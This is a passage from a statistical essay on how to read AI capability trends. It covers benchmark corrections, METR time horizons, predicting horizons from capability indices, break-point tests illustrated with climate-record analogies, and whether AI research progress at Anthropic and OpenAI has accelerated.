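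These two faults push the trend in opposite directions. A model that solved every other problem but failed those 82 would score about 84%, so progress would seem to slow as models approached that level. Exposure to the published solutions in training raises scores, probably more for newer models, because the solutions had been public for longer when those models were trained. A model that has memorized the original solution might pass a test that wrongly rejects other correct solutions.

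Dropping the 82 faulty problems would raise a score of 80% to as much as 96%, if the model had failed all of them. The corrected benchmark would therefore create an upward step in the trend unless analysts also recalculated the older results. They could do this from stored results for individual problems, without running the models again. Correcting for exposure in training is much harder and may require new problems. OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro in 2026, and any correction to that test should likewise distinguish faulty problems from exposure in training.

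### Partial credit on OSWorld and a new scale at Artificial Analysis

OSWorld 2.0 tests how well models operate a computer. All-or-nothing scoring gives a model credit only for finishing a task, while partial scoring also rewards progress. OpenAI's table uses partial scores and includes only tasks that work without internet access. In that table, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 65.7%, Claude Opus 5 scores 70.2% and Astra scores 72.6%.

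Suppose every task had five equally valuable steps, and a model's chance of completing each step didn't depend on the others. A model with a partial score of 65.7% would finish all five steps in 12% of tasks, and one with 72.6% would finish them in 20%. The partial score rises by about a tenth, while the all-or-nothing success rate rises by almost two thirds. Steps in real tasks depend on each other, so the actual difference would probably be smaller.

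Partial scoring shows early progress that an all-or-nothing score would miss, but it can make the last improvements look modest. All-or-nothing scores stay low until models can complete most steps reliably, and then rise quickly. Changing from all-or-nothing to partial scoring partway through a series creates a false jump, and the reverse change creates a false drop.

The three models in OpenAI's table were scored under the same rule. The benchmark's creators themselves ran Claude on the offline tasks. OpenAI did not use results from Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, because Anthropic had changed some tasks and the grading. Those results could be a sound measure of Fable 5.1, but combining them with the official results would be another splice.

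Unlike the FrontierMath corrections, the September changes to the Artificial Analysis index lowered the leading scores, including Astra's, which fell from 61 to 53. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) also gives Google's new model 53. Comparing that score with Astra's original 61 would put Google eight points behind, although the two models are tied on the revised index.

Artificial Analysis also has scores for older models on the new scale, so analysts can start a new series without an offset. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scores 30, so the gain between Google's two leading models is 23 points in a little over seven months. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell more than Astra's, from 58.7 to 41, which widened the gap between them from less than three points to 12.

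If older and weaker models generally lost more points than new ones, the revised index would show faster progress for the same models. The evidence that they did is mixed, because Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher than Astra on the old version but lost more points.

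## Can another index fill in for models that were never measured?

The newest models are the most likely to have no score. In August 2026, METR's page still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon, although GPT-5.5 had come out in April. Some analysts fill such gaps by predicting the horizon from the model's score on the ECI or other benchmarks. This can give a rough idea of how capable one model is, but it can't show whether the horizon trend has continued.

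### Late and missing results

METR added o3 to its chart the day OpenAI released it, but took 25 days to add Claude Opus 4.5 and 39 to add Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-5.2, released in December, appeared on 4 February. Each evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, six for each task. In theory the runs take a day, but software failures force restarts, and reviewers then have to check for reward hacking, so the process usually takes at least one to two weeks. METR also doesn't always add models in order of release. It added DeepSeek-R1 in March 2025 and the older DeepSeek-V3 in June.

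METR warns against treating its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. METR has limited capacity and prioritizes evaluations that help assess risks from autonomous AI. The chart also covers only public models, so it leaves out models that companies keep for internal use, such as the three recent Anthropic models that The Indian Express describes.

For the leading companies' closed 2026 models, analysts have to rely on scores from other tests, because the companies don't disclose training compute. Compute would otherwise be a natural stand-in, since models trained with more of it tend to be more capable.

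### How the record rule selects lucky scores

METR fits its trend only to models whose horizon is longer than that of every earlier release. This record rule keeps small, cheap models from pulling down a line meant to follow the frontier, but it selects models by the same noisy scores used to fit the trend. A model that scores too high by luck is more likely to be included and raises the threshold for later models, while one that scores too low is usually excluded.

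Suppose that a new model comes out every two months and the true horizon doubles every four:

| Model | Month | True horizon | Measured horizon | Record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60 min | 60 min | Yes |
| B | 2 | 85 min | 120 min | Yes |
| C | 4 | 120 min | 85 min | No |
| D | 6 | 170 min | 170 min | Yes |
| E | 8 | 240 min | 160 min | No |
| F | 10 | 340 min | 510 min | Yes |

On the logarithmic scale the six errors cancel out, and a line through all the models gives the correct doubling time of 4.0 months. The four records are 21% too high on average. A line through the records alone gives a doubling time of 3.5 months and puts the horizon in month 10 at 466 minutes, 37% above the true value.

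Now suppose a late result of 520 minutes arrives for model G, released in month 9. G becomes a record and F, the newest point, stops being one, so F drops out of the fit even though its score hasn't changed. The doubling time falls to 3.2 months.

The bias is small when each new record beats the last by much more than the noise. This is a poor assumption for recent models, because METR's interval for Opus 4.6 implies a standard error of almost one doubling. An analyst can avoid the bias by choosing models on other grounds, such as taking each leading company's flagship, and keeping them in the fit whether or not they set a record.

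### Predicting a horizon from the ECI

The usual substitute for a missing horizon is a regression:

log₂(horizon) = a + b × ECI

The analyst estimates a and b from models that have both measurements, then uses them to predict the horizon of a model that has only an ECI score. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, cites a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles about every five ECI points, which makes b about 0.2. If one model has an 80% horizon of two hours, the predicted horizon for a model that scores ten points higher would be eight hours.

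This puts the proxy at the recent end of the series, the reverse of the climate case, where thermometers supply the recent values. As in any proxy calibration, the relation has to hold outside the data used to fit it. Here it has to hold for the strongest models, which both measures handle worst. The standard error of a prediction, in doublings, is

s√(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(x_i − x̄)²)

where s is the scatter of the measured models around the line, n is their number, x is the new model's ECI, and x̄ is the mean of the measured models' scores x_i. With eight measured models spaced 1.5 points apart, the error is 1.2s for a model level with the strongest of them and 1.9s for one ten points stronger. The formula leaves out the uncertainty in the ECI itself. Epoch AI's interval for Claude Fable 5 is 6.4 points wide, which alone corresponds to a factor of 2.4 in the predicted horizon.

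The two measures also capture different kinds of progress, so a model can do well on one and not the other. A reader's comment on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that a higher ECI requires progress on several benchmarks that are difficult for other models, while a longer horizon requires more consistent success at long coding tasks. In 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 39 minutes for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, less than half of o3's, although the model was strong in other respects.

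The relation may not be a straight line, either. Horizons would rise quickly with the ECI across the flat stretch that Fithian found between two and 30 minutes, and more slowly above it. A line fitted across both ranges would be too steep for strong models and would overestimate their horizons.

### The forecast for Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, a forecaster tried to predict METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex before METR published them. The forecaster added four recent benchmarks to Epoch AI's data and re-estimated each model's capability from ten tests of difficult reasoning or multi-step work. The forecaster then regressed the logarithm of METR's time horizon on capability, using eight models released in 2025 after o3 and giving the strongest up to twice the weight of the weakest.

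The two new models had only three or four published scores each. They shared only one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, on which Codex scored 65% and Opus 63%. Yet the regression put Opus far ahead, mostly because of its very high score on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, for which Codex had no score. The forecaster suspected that both companies had published their most flattering results, and settled on 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 for Codex. A poll of the forecaster's Twitter followers had given 7.9 hours for Opus and 8.7 for Codex.

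Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores, which lowered the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 and raised that of SWE-bench Pro. In the new fit, Codex was slightly ahead of Opus, though neither had any new scores, and Gemini had the highest estimate, at 11 hours. The ECI is meant to update this way, but one new model can easily change the order of models that have so few scores.

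METR measured about 12 hours for Opus, more than for Codex, so the new fit had the order wrong. The predicted 8.7 hours is harder to judge because METR's own result is so uncertain. Lee quotes METR's David Rein, who called the measurement "extremely noisy."

The forecaster also used horizons from before METR's March correction. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the mistake had widened the gap between weak and strong models, so a line fitted to the old values was probably a little too steep. Anyone using the mapping now would need to refit it to the corrected values.

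### Claude Mythos Preview as a test

A better test came with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic shows its AECI scores only on a chart, so AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reads the values off it and regresses METR's horizons on them. The fit explains more than 99% of the variance in 50% horizons. This is less impressive than it sounds, because any two measures that rise steadily from one model to the next will be strongly correlated.

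| Model and success rate | First prediction | Revised prediction | METR's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, 50% | 18.8 hours | 15.4 hours | None |
| Claude Opus 4.7, 80% | 2.6 hours | 2.2 hours | None |
| Mythos Preview, 50% | 40.3 hours | 33.8 hours | At least 16 hours (early version) |
| Mythos Preview, 80% | 5.5 hours | 4.6 hours | 3.1 hours (early version) |

AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* gives the revised predictions. Anthropic had scored Opus 4.8 on 11 evaluations instead of the earlier 25, and apparently recalculated the other models on the same smaller set. That change alone lowered the predictions by 15% to 18%. Anthropic's first chart had also anchored the scale to the wrong release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Such a mistake affects a regression only if it mixes editions, because a and b adjust to the scale when all the scores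 come from one edition.

METR's 80% result was 0.8 doublings below the first prediction. AB Statistical Consulting notes that METR tested a version from February or March, while the AECI score belonged to the version launched on 7 April. The UK AI Security Institute had found a substantial gap between the two versions on some cybersecurity tests. The difference between versions could plausibly explain the shortfall, but it also means that nobody has yet checked the prediction against the version it was made for.

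METR's November update gives reason to suspect that the predicted 50% horizon was too long. The regression predicted roughly a working week for Mythos Preview in April, and Faisal reports about the same for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Unless there was almost no progress in those five months, either the prediction was too long or the new task suite gives shorter horizons than the old one would have.

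### Forecasts built on horizons

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will automate AI research. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the project's estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, after switching to TH1.1 and adding Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon that he thinks an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

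An 80% horizon of one hour has to double 11 times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. That takes five years if the doubling time is 5.5 months, but less than four if it is 4 months.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, use horizons to set how much effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) an Automated Coder would require. They say this method has "huge weaknesses". It is unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree about how far growth will exceed an exponential. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* finds four reasonable curves that fit the TH1.1 results equally well but give very different forecasts, so the data can't resolve this disagreement.

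Lifland and colleagues now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers, but this method also depends on the ECI. In surveys, Anthropic's staff reported that uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the part above 1 had doubled about every two months. Because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term ECI trend, Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. An error in the recent ECI scores would therefore affect the uplift forecast.

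### Naam's comparison with real research work

In November 2026, Naam objected that horizons extrapolated this way are far longer than the tasks AI completes in practice. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often AI succeeds at internal research tasks of different lengths. Naam finds 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. The horizons predicted from the ECI are roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times as long.

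A 33-fold gap is five doublings. By Naam's rule of thumb, that equals 25 ECI points, or nearly two years of progress at Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year.

Much of the gap may arise because METR times skilled people who are new to the task. METR acknowledges on its page that experts with the usual context would probably be faster. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers. Dividing the 33-fold gap by that range leaves a gap of about two- to sevenfold. Naam accepts that familiarity could account for up to a tenfold difference.

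The kind of work also matters. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, explains that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. METR likewise found that AI agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole than when it used automatic tests. Naam's comparison is therefore good evidence that a predicted horizon of nine hours doesn't mean nine hours of ordinary research work.

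Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-work horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. If so, the growth rate doesn't apply to real work either. But four months is a short period, and researchers may give AI harder and vaguer tasks as it improves, which would hold down the measured success rate.

Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, uses Naam's chart to question forecasts of very short timelines. Ten days before Naam wrote, the AI Futures Project had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expected AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers sometime in 2027. They relied mainly on METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had sped up, and one of their methods extrapolates the research speed-up per ECI point. Naam's data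 cover OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic has not released comparable figures, so the two sides partly describe different companies. AI could also speed up research by doing many short tasks while still failing at long ones.

### Plotting a prediction and fitting a trend to it

A predicted horizon may go on a chart if readers can't mistake it for a measurement. It needs a different marker, its full prediction interval, and a note stating the ECI edition and the models used to fit the regression. The model's ECI should also lie within the range of models with reliable horizons. A predicted 50% horizon of 40 hours fails this condition, because METR has no reliable TH1.1 measurement above 16 hours. Once METR publishes a result for the model, that result should replace the prediction.

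Using predictions to estimate the trend is much harder to justify. Every predicted point lies exactly on the regression line, so a trend through such points is the ECI trend multiplied by b. If ECI rises 14 points a year and each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to five points, the doubling time comes out at 4.3 months, whatever has happened to measured horizons. This result would only repeat Epoch AI's trend, though it would look like independent support for METR's. Adding more predicted models would not help, because an error in b affects them all.

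It is better to fit the two trends separately and see whether they agree. Predictions can still help check whether a gap between measured models matters. The analyst draws many possible horizons for the missing model, with new values of a and b each time, and sees whether any likely horizon would change the slope or the set of records. A prediction should not be the last point in the main fit, where it would have the most influence on the slope and the least evidence behind it.

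## Has AI progress sped up, or does the end of the series only make it look so?

Two claims of acceleration have good support. The best scores on the ECI have risen about twice as fast since 2024 as before, and Anthropic's own models have improved about twice as fast since late 2025 as in the preceding years. The speed-ups occurred at different times and in different series, so they don't combine into a fourfold increase for the whole field. In both cases analysts fitted a trend that is allowed to bend, and it is easy to find a bend near the end of a series even when the rate of progress hasn't changed.

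### Fitting a trend with two slopes

A two-slope fit adds one term to an ordinary trend line:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − k)

Here t is the release date and k is the breakpoint. Before k the last term is zero and the slope is b. After k the slope is b + c, so the slope ratio is (b + c)/b. The two lines meet at k, so this fit allows a change of pace but not a sudden jump.

Suppose nine models come out at equal intervals, each exactly one point better than the one before. By chance, the newest model scores one point higher than it should. The table shows the fit's results for four breakpoints.

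| Breakpoint | Slope before | Slope after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third model | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| Fifth model | 0.95 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| Seventh model | 0.98 | 1.45 | 1.48 |
| Eighth model | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

A line with a break at the eighth model passes exactly through all nine scores. One lucky score would therefore lead an analyst who picked the best-fitting breakpoint to report that the rate of progress had doubled.

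An ordinary significance test is unreliable when the analyst picks the break date after seeing the data, because the test assumes that the date was fixed beforehand. Searching for the best date is like running many tests and keeping the strongest result. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure for ten dates is lower, but still well above 5%.

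Richard Quandt suggested in 1960 that analysts test for a break at every possible date and use the largest test statistic. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) gives the threshold that this statistic has to exceed. If a single coefficient may change, and the search skips the first and last 15% of the data, the estimated change has to be about three times its standard error, compared with about two for a date fixed in advance. The search skips the ends because a break there would depend on very few points. Andrews's threshold is for long series without a trend, so an analyst with a dozen AI models would do better to simulate one by generating many straight-line series with realistic noise, searching each for its best break, and counting how often the slope ratio is at least as large as in the real data.

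### The pause and the surge in global warming

Climate scientists have had to assess both apparent slowdowns and apparent accelerations in warming. Many people saw a pause after 1998, but a strong El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific, had made that year exceptionally hot. Karl and colleagues corrected the sea temperature record, which removed part of the pause, but it was still unclear whether the rest needed an explanation.

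Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill (2017), in *Global temperature evolution*, found that steady warming since the 1970s plus ordinary year-to-year variation accounted for the temperature data, including the supposed slowdown. The three record years in a row from 2014 to 2016 also fit this pattern, so they were no evidence of acceleration. They criticised earlier claims of a pause for choosing the start date after looking at the data. They also objected to fitting separate trend lines that don't meet, because a low slope after the break may only compensate for an unexplained jump there.

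Beaulieu and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, searched four temperature records up to 2023 for a change of slope. Despite the record heat of 2023, they found none after the 1970s in most of the records. They also calculated that a recent increase in the warming rate would have to be at least 55% to be detectable, so their test could have missed a smaller surge.

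In *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* (2025), Foster and Rahmstorf then reduced the noise by removing the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun from the record. In the adjusted data, warming after 2015 was significantly faster than in any earlier ten-year period since 1945. So two of the three researchers who had rejected the pause later accepted the surge, using much the same standards. The adjustment involves choices, but it revealed a real bend years before the raw data would have.

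Beaulieu's calculation is useful for AI too. Suppose a new model comes out every three months for four years, scores rise 14 points a year (Epoch AI's figure for the ECI frontier), and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The table gives the smallest estimated speed-up that would count as significant, using 1.96 standard errors if the date of the speed-up was fixed in advance and Andrews's threshold if it was found by searching.

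| Time since the break | Date fixed in advance | Date found by searching |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 24% | 36% |
| 6 months | 47% | 71% |
| 3 months | 95% | 143% |

A doubling of the rate is easy to detect with a year of data, even after a search, but not with three months. These figures assume independent errors, so they don't cover a fault that affects all the recent models.

### The 2024 bend at the frontier

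Epoch AI fitted two slopes to the record ECI scores up to December 2025 and found that growth was about 90% faster after April 2024, at around 15 points a year, which implies roughly 8 points a year before then. The date is slightly odd because it comes five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The two fitted lines have to meet, so they can only accommodate a sudden jump by bending early, which may explain the gap.

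Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a more thorough test. It uses the ECI, METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each, including a straight line, a line with a possible break, a quadratic and a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date, predicted the results of later models, then added one more model and repeated this. It judged the curves mainly by their prediction error over the following six months, a period it had chosen in advance.

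On three of the four measures, separate lines for reasoning models and the rest gave the best predictions. The reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast. Epoch AI split the models by type, so it didn't have to search for a break date. However, the split was an obvious choice only because reasoning models had done so well.

Epoch AI also repeated the analysis with the main releases of three companies instead of only the record-setting models, and with daily values, so that a run of frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress. The conclusion held each time, which addresses two of the more likely ways the data could have created a false bend.

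WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line fitted it best. It gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before the reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change in the trend. The other three measures lean heavily towards programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. They also overlap, because the ECI includes benchmarks from both fields, so they count as fewer than three independent confirmations.

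METR's horizons are the weakest of the three, because some of their bend in 2024 may come from the flat stretch that Fithian found in the scale. A Bayesian model also fits the TH1.1 results about equally well whether the trend is a straight line, either of two accelerating curves or a curve that levels off. This does not necessarily contradict Epoch AI's finding, because the Bayesian comparison measures how well each version predicts results on individual tasks. It estimates each AI model's ability partly from that model's other results, so the assumed trend has little influence on the predictions. Predicting the results of later models, as Epoch AI did, is a better test of the trend, but several accelerating curves did well on that test and Epoch AI could not settle on a precise rate.

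The UK AI Security Institute reported faster progress in cybersecurity, where it revised its estimate of the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7, a 70% increase in the growth rate. The revision does not test whether the trend changed, because the new estimate may cover different tasks and models as well as different dates. Later models exceeded the revised trend, which is better evidence of acceleration because the institute had estimated that trend before those models were tested. But this evidence covers only one kind of work and a short period.

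The frontier has advanced at a steady rate since 2024. Epoch AI estimated about 15 points a year from data up to December 2025 and 14 from data up to September 2026, a difference that new editions of the index could easily produce. METR's time horizons don't clearly show a second change in trend either, since the doubling time reported in November lies between METR's two January figures.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

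Anthropic's models are the main evidence for a more recent speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an investigation from 12 August to 29 October. According to the blogger thezvi, who quotes the assessment at length, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews with key staff.

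The AECI growth ratio of 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) means that Anthropic made nearly two years of progress at the old rate between October 2025 and October 2026. Overall, METR thinks that capabilities on well-specified tasks are improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. METR's wider range is the better one to quote because it describes the capabilities themselves, rather than an index meant to track them.

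METR places the break in October 2025, which gives it a full year of data after the change and falls just before Claude Opus 4.5. The choice is reasonable, but METR could not have made it without knowing the trend, since Anthropic's scores had visibly turned upwards by April 2026. thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they are unlikely to have deliberately searched for a date that would show one. Choosing a date after looking at a chart is still a mild form of search. If the interval was calculated with the break fixed at October 2025, it leaves out the uncertainty about when the change began.

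The break date has made a large difference before. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports growth at 4.28 times the old rate during the two months up to Claude Mythos Preview, which amounts to more than eight months of progress at the old rate. An earlier break date gave a ratio of 1.86. Anthropic's later estimates are lower. According to thezvi, its system card (the technical report that accompanies a new model) for Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, and the card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. As data accumulated, the extreme figure disappeared but figures between 1.5 and 2 remained, which is what usually happens when a short window exaggerates a real change.

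### A jump or a steeper line?

The 1.9 figure describes the average pace after the break, and a single jump can raise that average as much as a steady speedup can. Anthropic's trend line through Opus 4.6 rose 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, about five months ahead of the trend, but Opus 4.7, which followed it, scored only one point above.

At 1.9 times the old rate, a year brings almost 11 months of extra progress. Mythos Preview's lead at its launch accounts for nearly half of that, and without it the year's growth would be about 1.5 times the old rate. This calculation is rough because Anthropic has changed the set of evaluations behind the AECI since it published the earlier figures, but it shows how much the estimated speed-up depends on one model.

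dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, reached a similar result with modified versions of METR's chart. The variants that allow for a jump fit the data quite well:

| Fit | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| METR: one bend in October 2025, no jump | 1.9 |
| dprkay: jump and change of slope at Mythos Preview | 1.63 |
| dprkay: jump, with the change of slope ten weeks after an early Mythos Preview | 1.69 |

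dprkay added the delay because a new model can't speed up research until people have learned to use it. These are informal fits to a chart with wide error bars, and dprkay also allows that the bend could be noise. But a jump without any change in slope fits badly once the unreleased models are included. thezvi makes the same point. With public models alone, someone could argue for a step at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate, and the newest internal models rule that out.

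Forecasts depend a good deal on whether a company made a single jump or is now progressing faster. On the old AECI scale, a company that had jumped once and returned to its former pace would gain 13.6 points in the next year. At 1.6 times that pace it would gain 22 points, and at 1.9 times, 26.

A larger model is one possible reason for a jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belongs to a new class of models larger than Opus, and suggests that progress could slow again as training compute returns to its trend. It also warns that Anthropic may optimise more for its internal benchmarks than for public ones, which would inflate its scores compared with Epoch AI's. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. dprkay suggests that this is compatible with a jump, because Mythos Preview may have been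 on the compute trend while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were well below it.

### Unreleased models and a slow start

Adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Including them makes sense because the subject is progress inside Anthropic, where researchers already use these models. But most of them are recent. The Indian Express lists Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026, and one much older model called Unreleased 2022. The series therefore represents Anthropic's internal frontier in 2024 and most of 2025 mainly through released models.

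A constant delay between training and release would not affect the slope, as long as the analyst dated every model in the same way. Dating older models by their release and new ones by an earlier stage would distort it. If that made the latest point two months too early, a year's growth would seem to take ten months, and a true ratio of 1.6 would come out as 1.9.

Some evidence suggests that the real effect is smaller. dprkay points out that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates on METR's chart as public models, and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. That gap is about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. Model 4 has more influence because it is the last point and scored very well. A fair check would use the best model inside Anthropic at regular dates since 2024, whether or not the company released it.

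The earlier slope matters as much as the recent one because the ratio divides the recent slope by the earlier one. Infobae reports METR's caveat that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's recent growth were 29 points a year, an earlier rate of 15 would give a ratio of 1.9, and an earlier rate of 18 would give 1.6.

METR also warns that the AECI measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the general improvement. The same limitation applies to Epoch AI's 2024 result. A constant bias would cancel out of a ratio. The bias inflates the ratio only if training has concentrated more on easily checked tasks in the past year than before, which is plausible because reinforcement learning works well on them.

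### OpenAI's measurements of its own progress

OpenAI's own published series has not sped up nearly as much on the most comparable measure. OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Epoch AI's rate for the whole frontier since late 2024 is 14 points a year. The difference is 17%, less than the 36% that would be needed with a year of data in the example above. The two rates also cover different companies as well as different periods, so the difference is weak evidence of any speed-up.

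Success rates on OpenAI's own research work have risen quickly. The same article gives these figures for tasks that would take a person several hours:

| Length of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Measurements from two dates can show progress, but at least three are needed to show acceleration. Success rates can also change with the mix of tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of cases when they monitored training runs and in 25% when they wrote code for running models. An even mix of the two would give an overall rate of 52%. If researchers trusted the agents with more of the difficult work, so that coding made up three quarters of the tasks, the rate would fall to 38.5% without any change in the agents. OpenAI acknowledges that staff may have changed what they delegate.

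It is also unsafe to join the first edition of this series to the second. OpenAI published *Research acceleration* in September 2026 and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that November, and Naam notes that the November data use an updated method. In September, OpenAI cautioned that the overall pace of research would probably not keep up with measures like these.

In November 2026, OpenAI also published a series that does bend sharply. It tracks pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before the later training that teaches it to reason and carry out tasks. The measure is log-perplexity:

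log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ ln p_i

Here N is the number of tokens in a text held out of the training data, and p_i is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Better predictions give a lower value. With natural logarithms, a value of 0.76 means that the model's average uncertainty is about that of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, describes the result. There was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, apart from a better score for the larger GPT-4.5. From GPT-5.3 onwards the values fell quickly, with a very large improvement by GPT-6.2 and a further one in an unreleased model.

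Some of the flat stretch may come from a splice. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer divides a passage into 900 tokens instead of 1,000, a model that predicts the passage equally well spreads the same total uncertainty over fewer tokens. Its log-perplexity rises from 0.80 to 0.89, so it looks worse. A shift like this could have hidden real progress between the two models and made the later improvement look more like a turning point. It would not explain the fall after GPT-5.2 if the models on both sides used the same tokenizer. Dividing the total uncertainty by the number of bytes instead of tokens would avoid the problem.

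The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact, and OpenAI admits that it had little held-out text to test on. thezvi doubts that an artifact explains it. Even if the bend is real, pretraining is only one source of a model's capabilities. The ECI frontier rose steadily through most of the period in which OpenAI's pretraining barely improved, because later stages of training produced the gains. A faster fall in log-perplexity therefore doesn't translate directly into faster overall progress, and OpenAI's internal ECI has so far shown little sign of a speedup. The new measure could still be useful for comparing companies' models. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's text with the same tokenizer and got 0.819, close to the result for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

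### Why the rate might have changed

There is much less public evidence on whether AI itself caused the speed-up at Anthropic. METR believes that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, about 80% by its very uncertain estimate, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, offered a simpler explanation a few days after the assessment came out. The frontier's acceleration in 2024 was really OpenAI's, which came with its reasoning models, and Anthropic showed no bend at that time. Anthropic's own bend came in late 2025, is visible in the public ECI, and is about the same size. Both companies may therefore have had one speed-up of about two times from the same training method, with Anthropic getting there later. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to AI agents, because the agents of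 2024 were not good enough.

This explanation fits the steady frontier well, because Anthropic could double its pace without changing the overall trend as long as it was catching up. The timing fits less well. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could already reason at length, in February 2025, eight months before METR's break, though it could still have expanded this kind of training later. The explanation will be easier to judge now that Anthropic has reached the front, because the frontier ECI will also have to steepen if Anthropic keeps up its recent pace.

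Naam likewise accepts that Anthropic has accelerated but thinks that much of this was catching up. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding about compute covers only part of this explanation, since a company can also hire more people. According to dprkay, two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's assessment named hiring as the biggest or one of the two biggest factors. Another favoured a cause unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was.

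The psychologist Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis raised a more basic objection to charts of this kind in 2025. They argued that the time a task takes a person is a poor measure of how hard it is for AI, so the slope of METR's original plot has no clear meaning. Fithian's flat stretch partly supports them. The objection applies only indirectly to the AECI, which doesn't use human times, but its units are no easier to connect with real work. The AECI's growth rate could double without useful abilities arriving twice as fast.

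Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes the fullest case that AI is causing the speed-up. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress must become 1 + 1/s times as fast for overall progress to double in speed, where s is the share of progress that normally comes from better algorithms. This gives 3 times when s is a half and 2.5 times when s is two thirds, in line with Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3.

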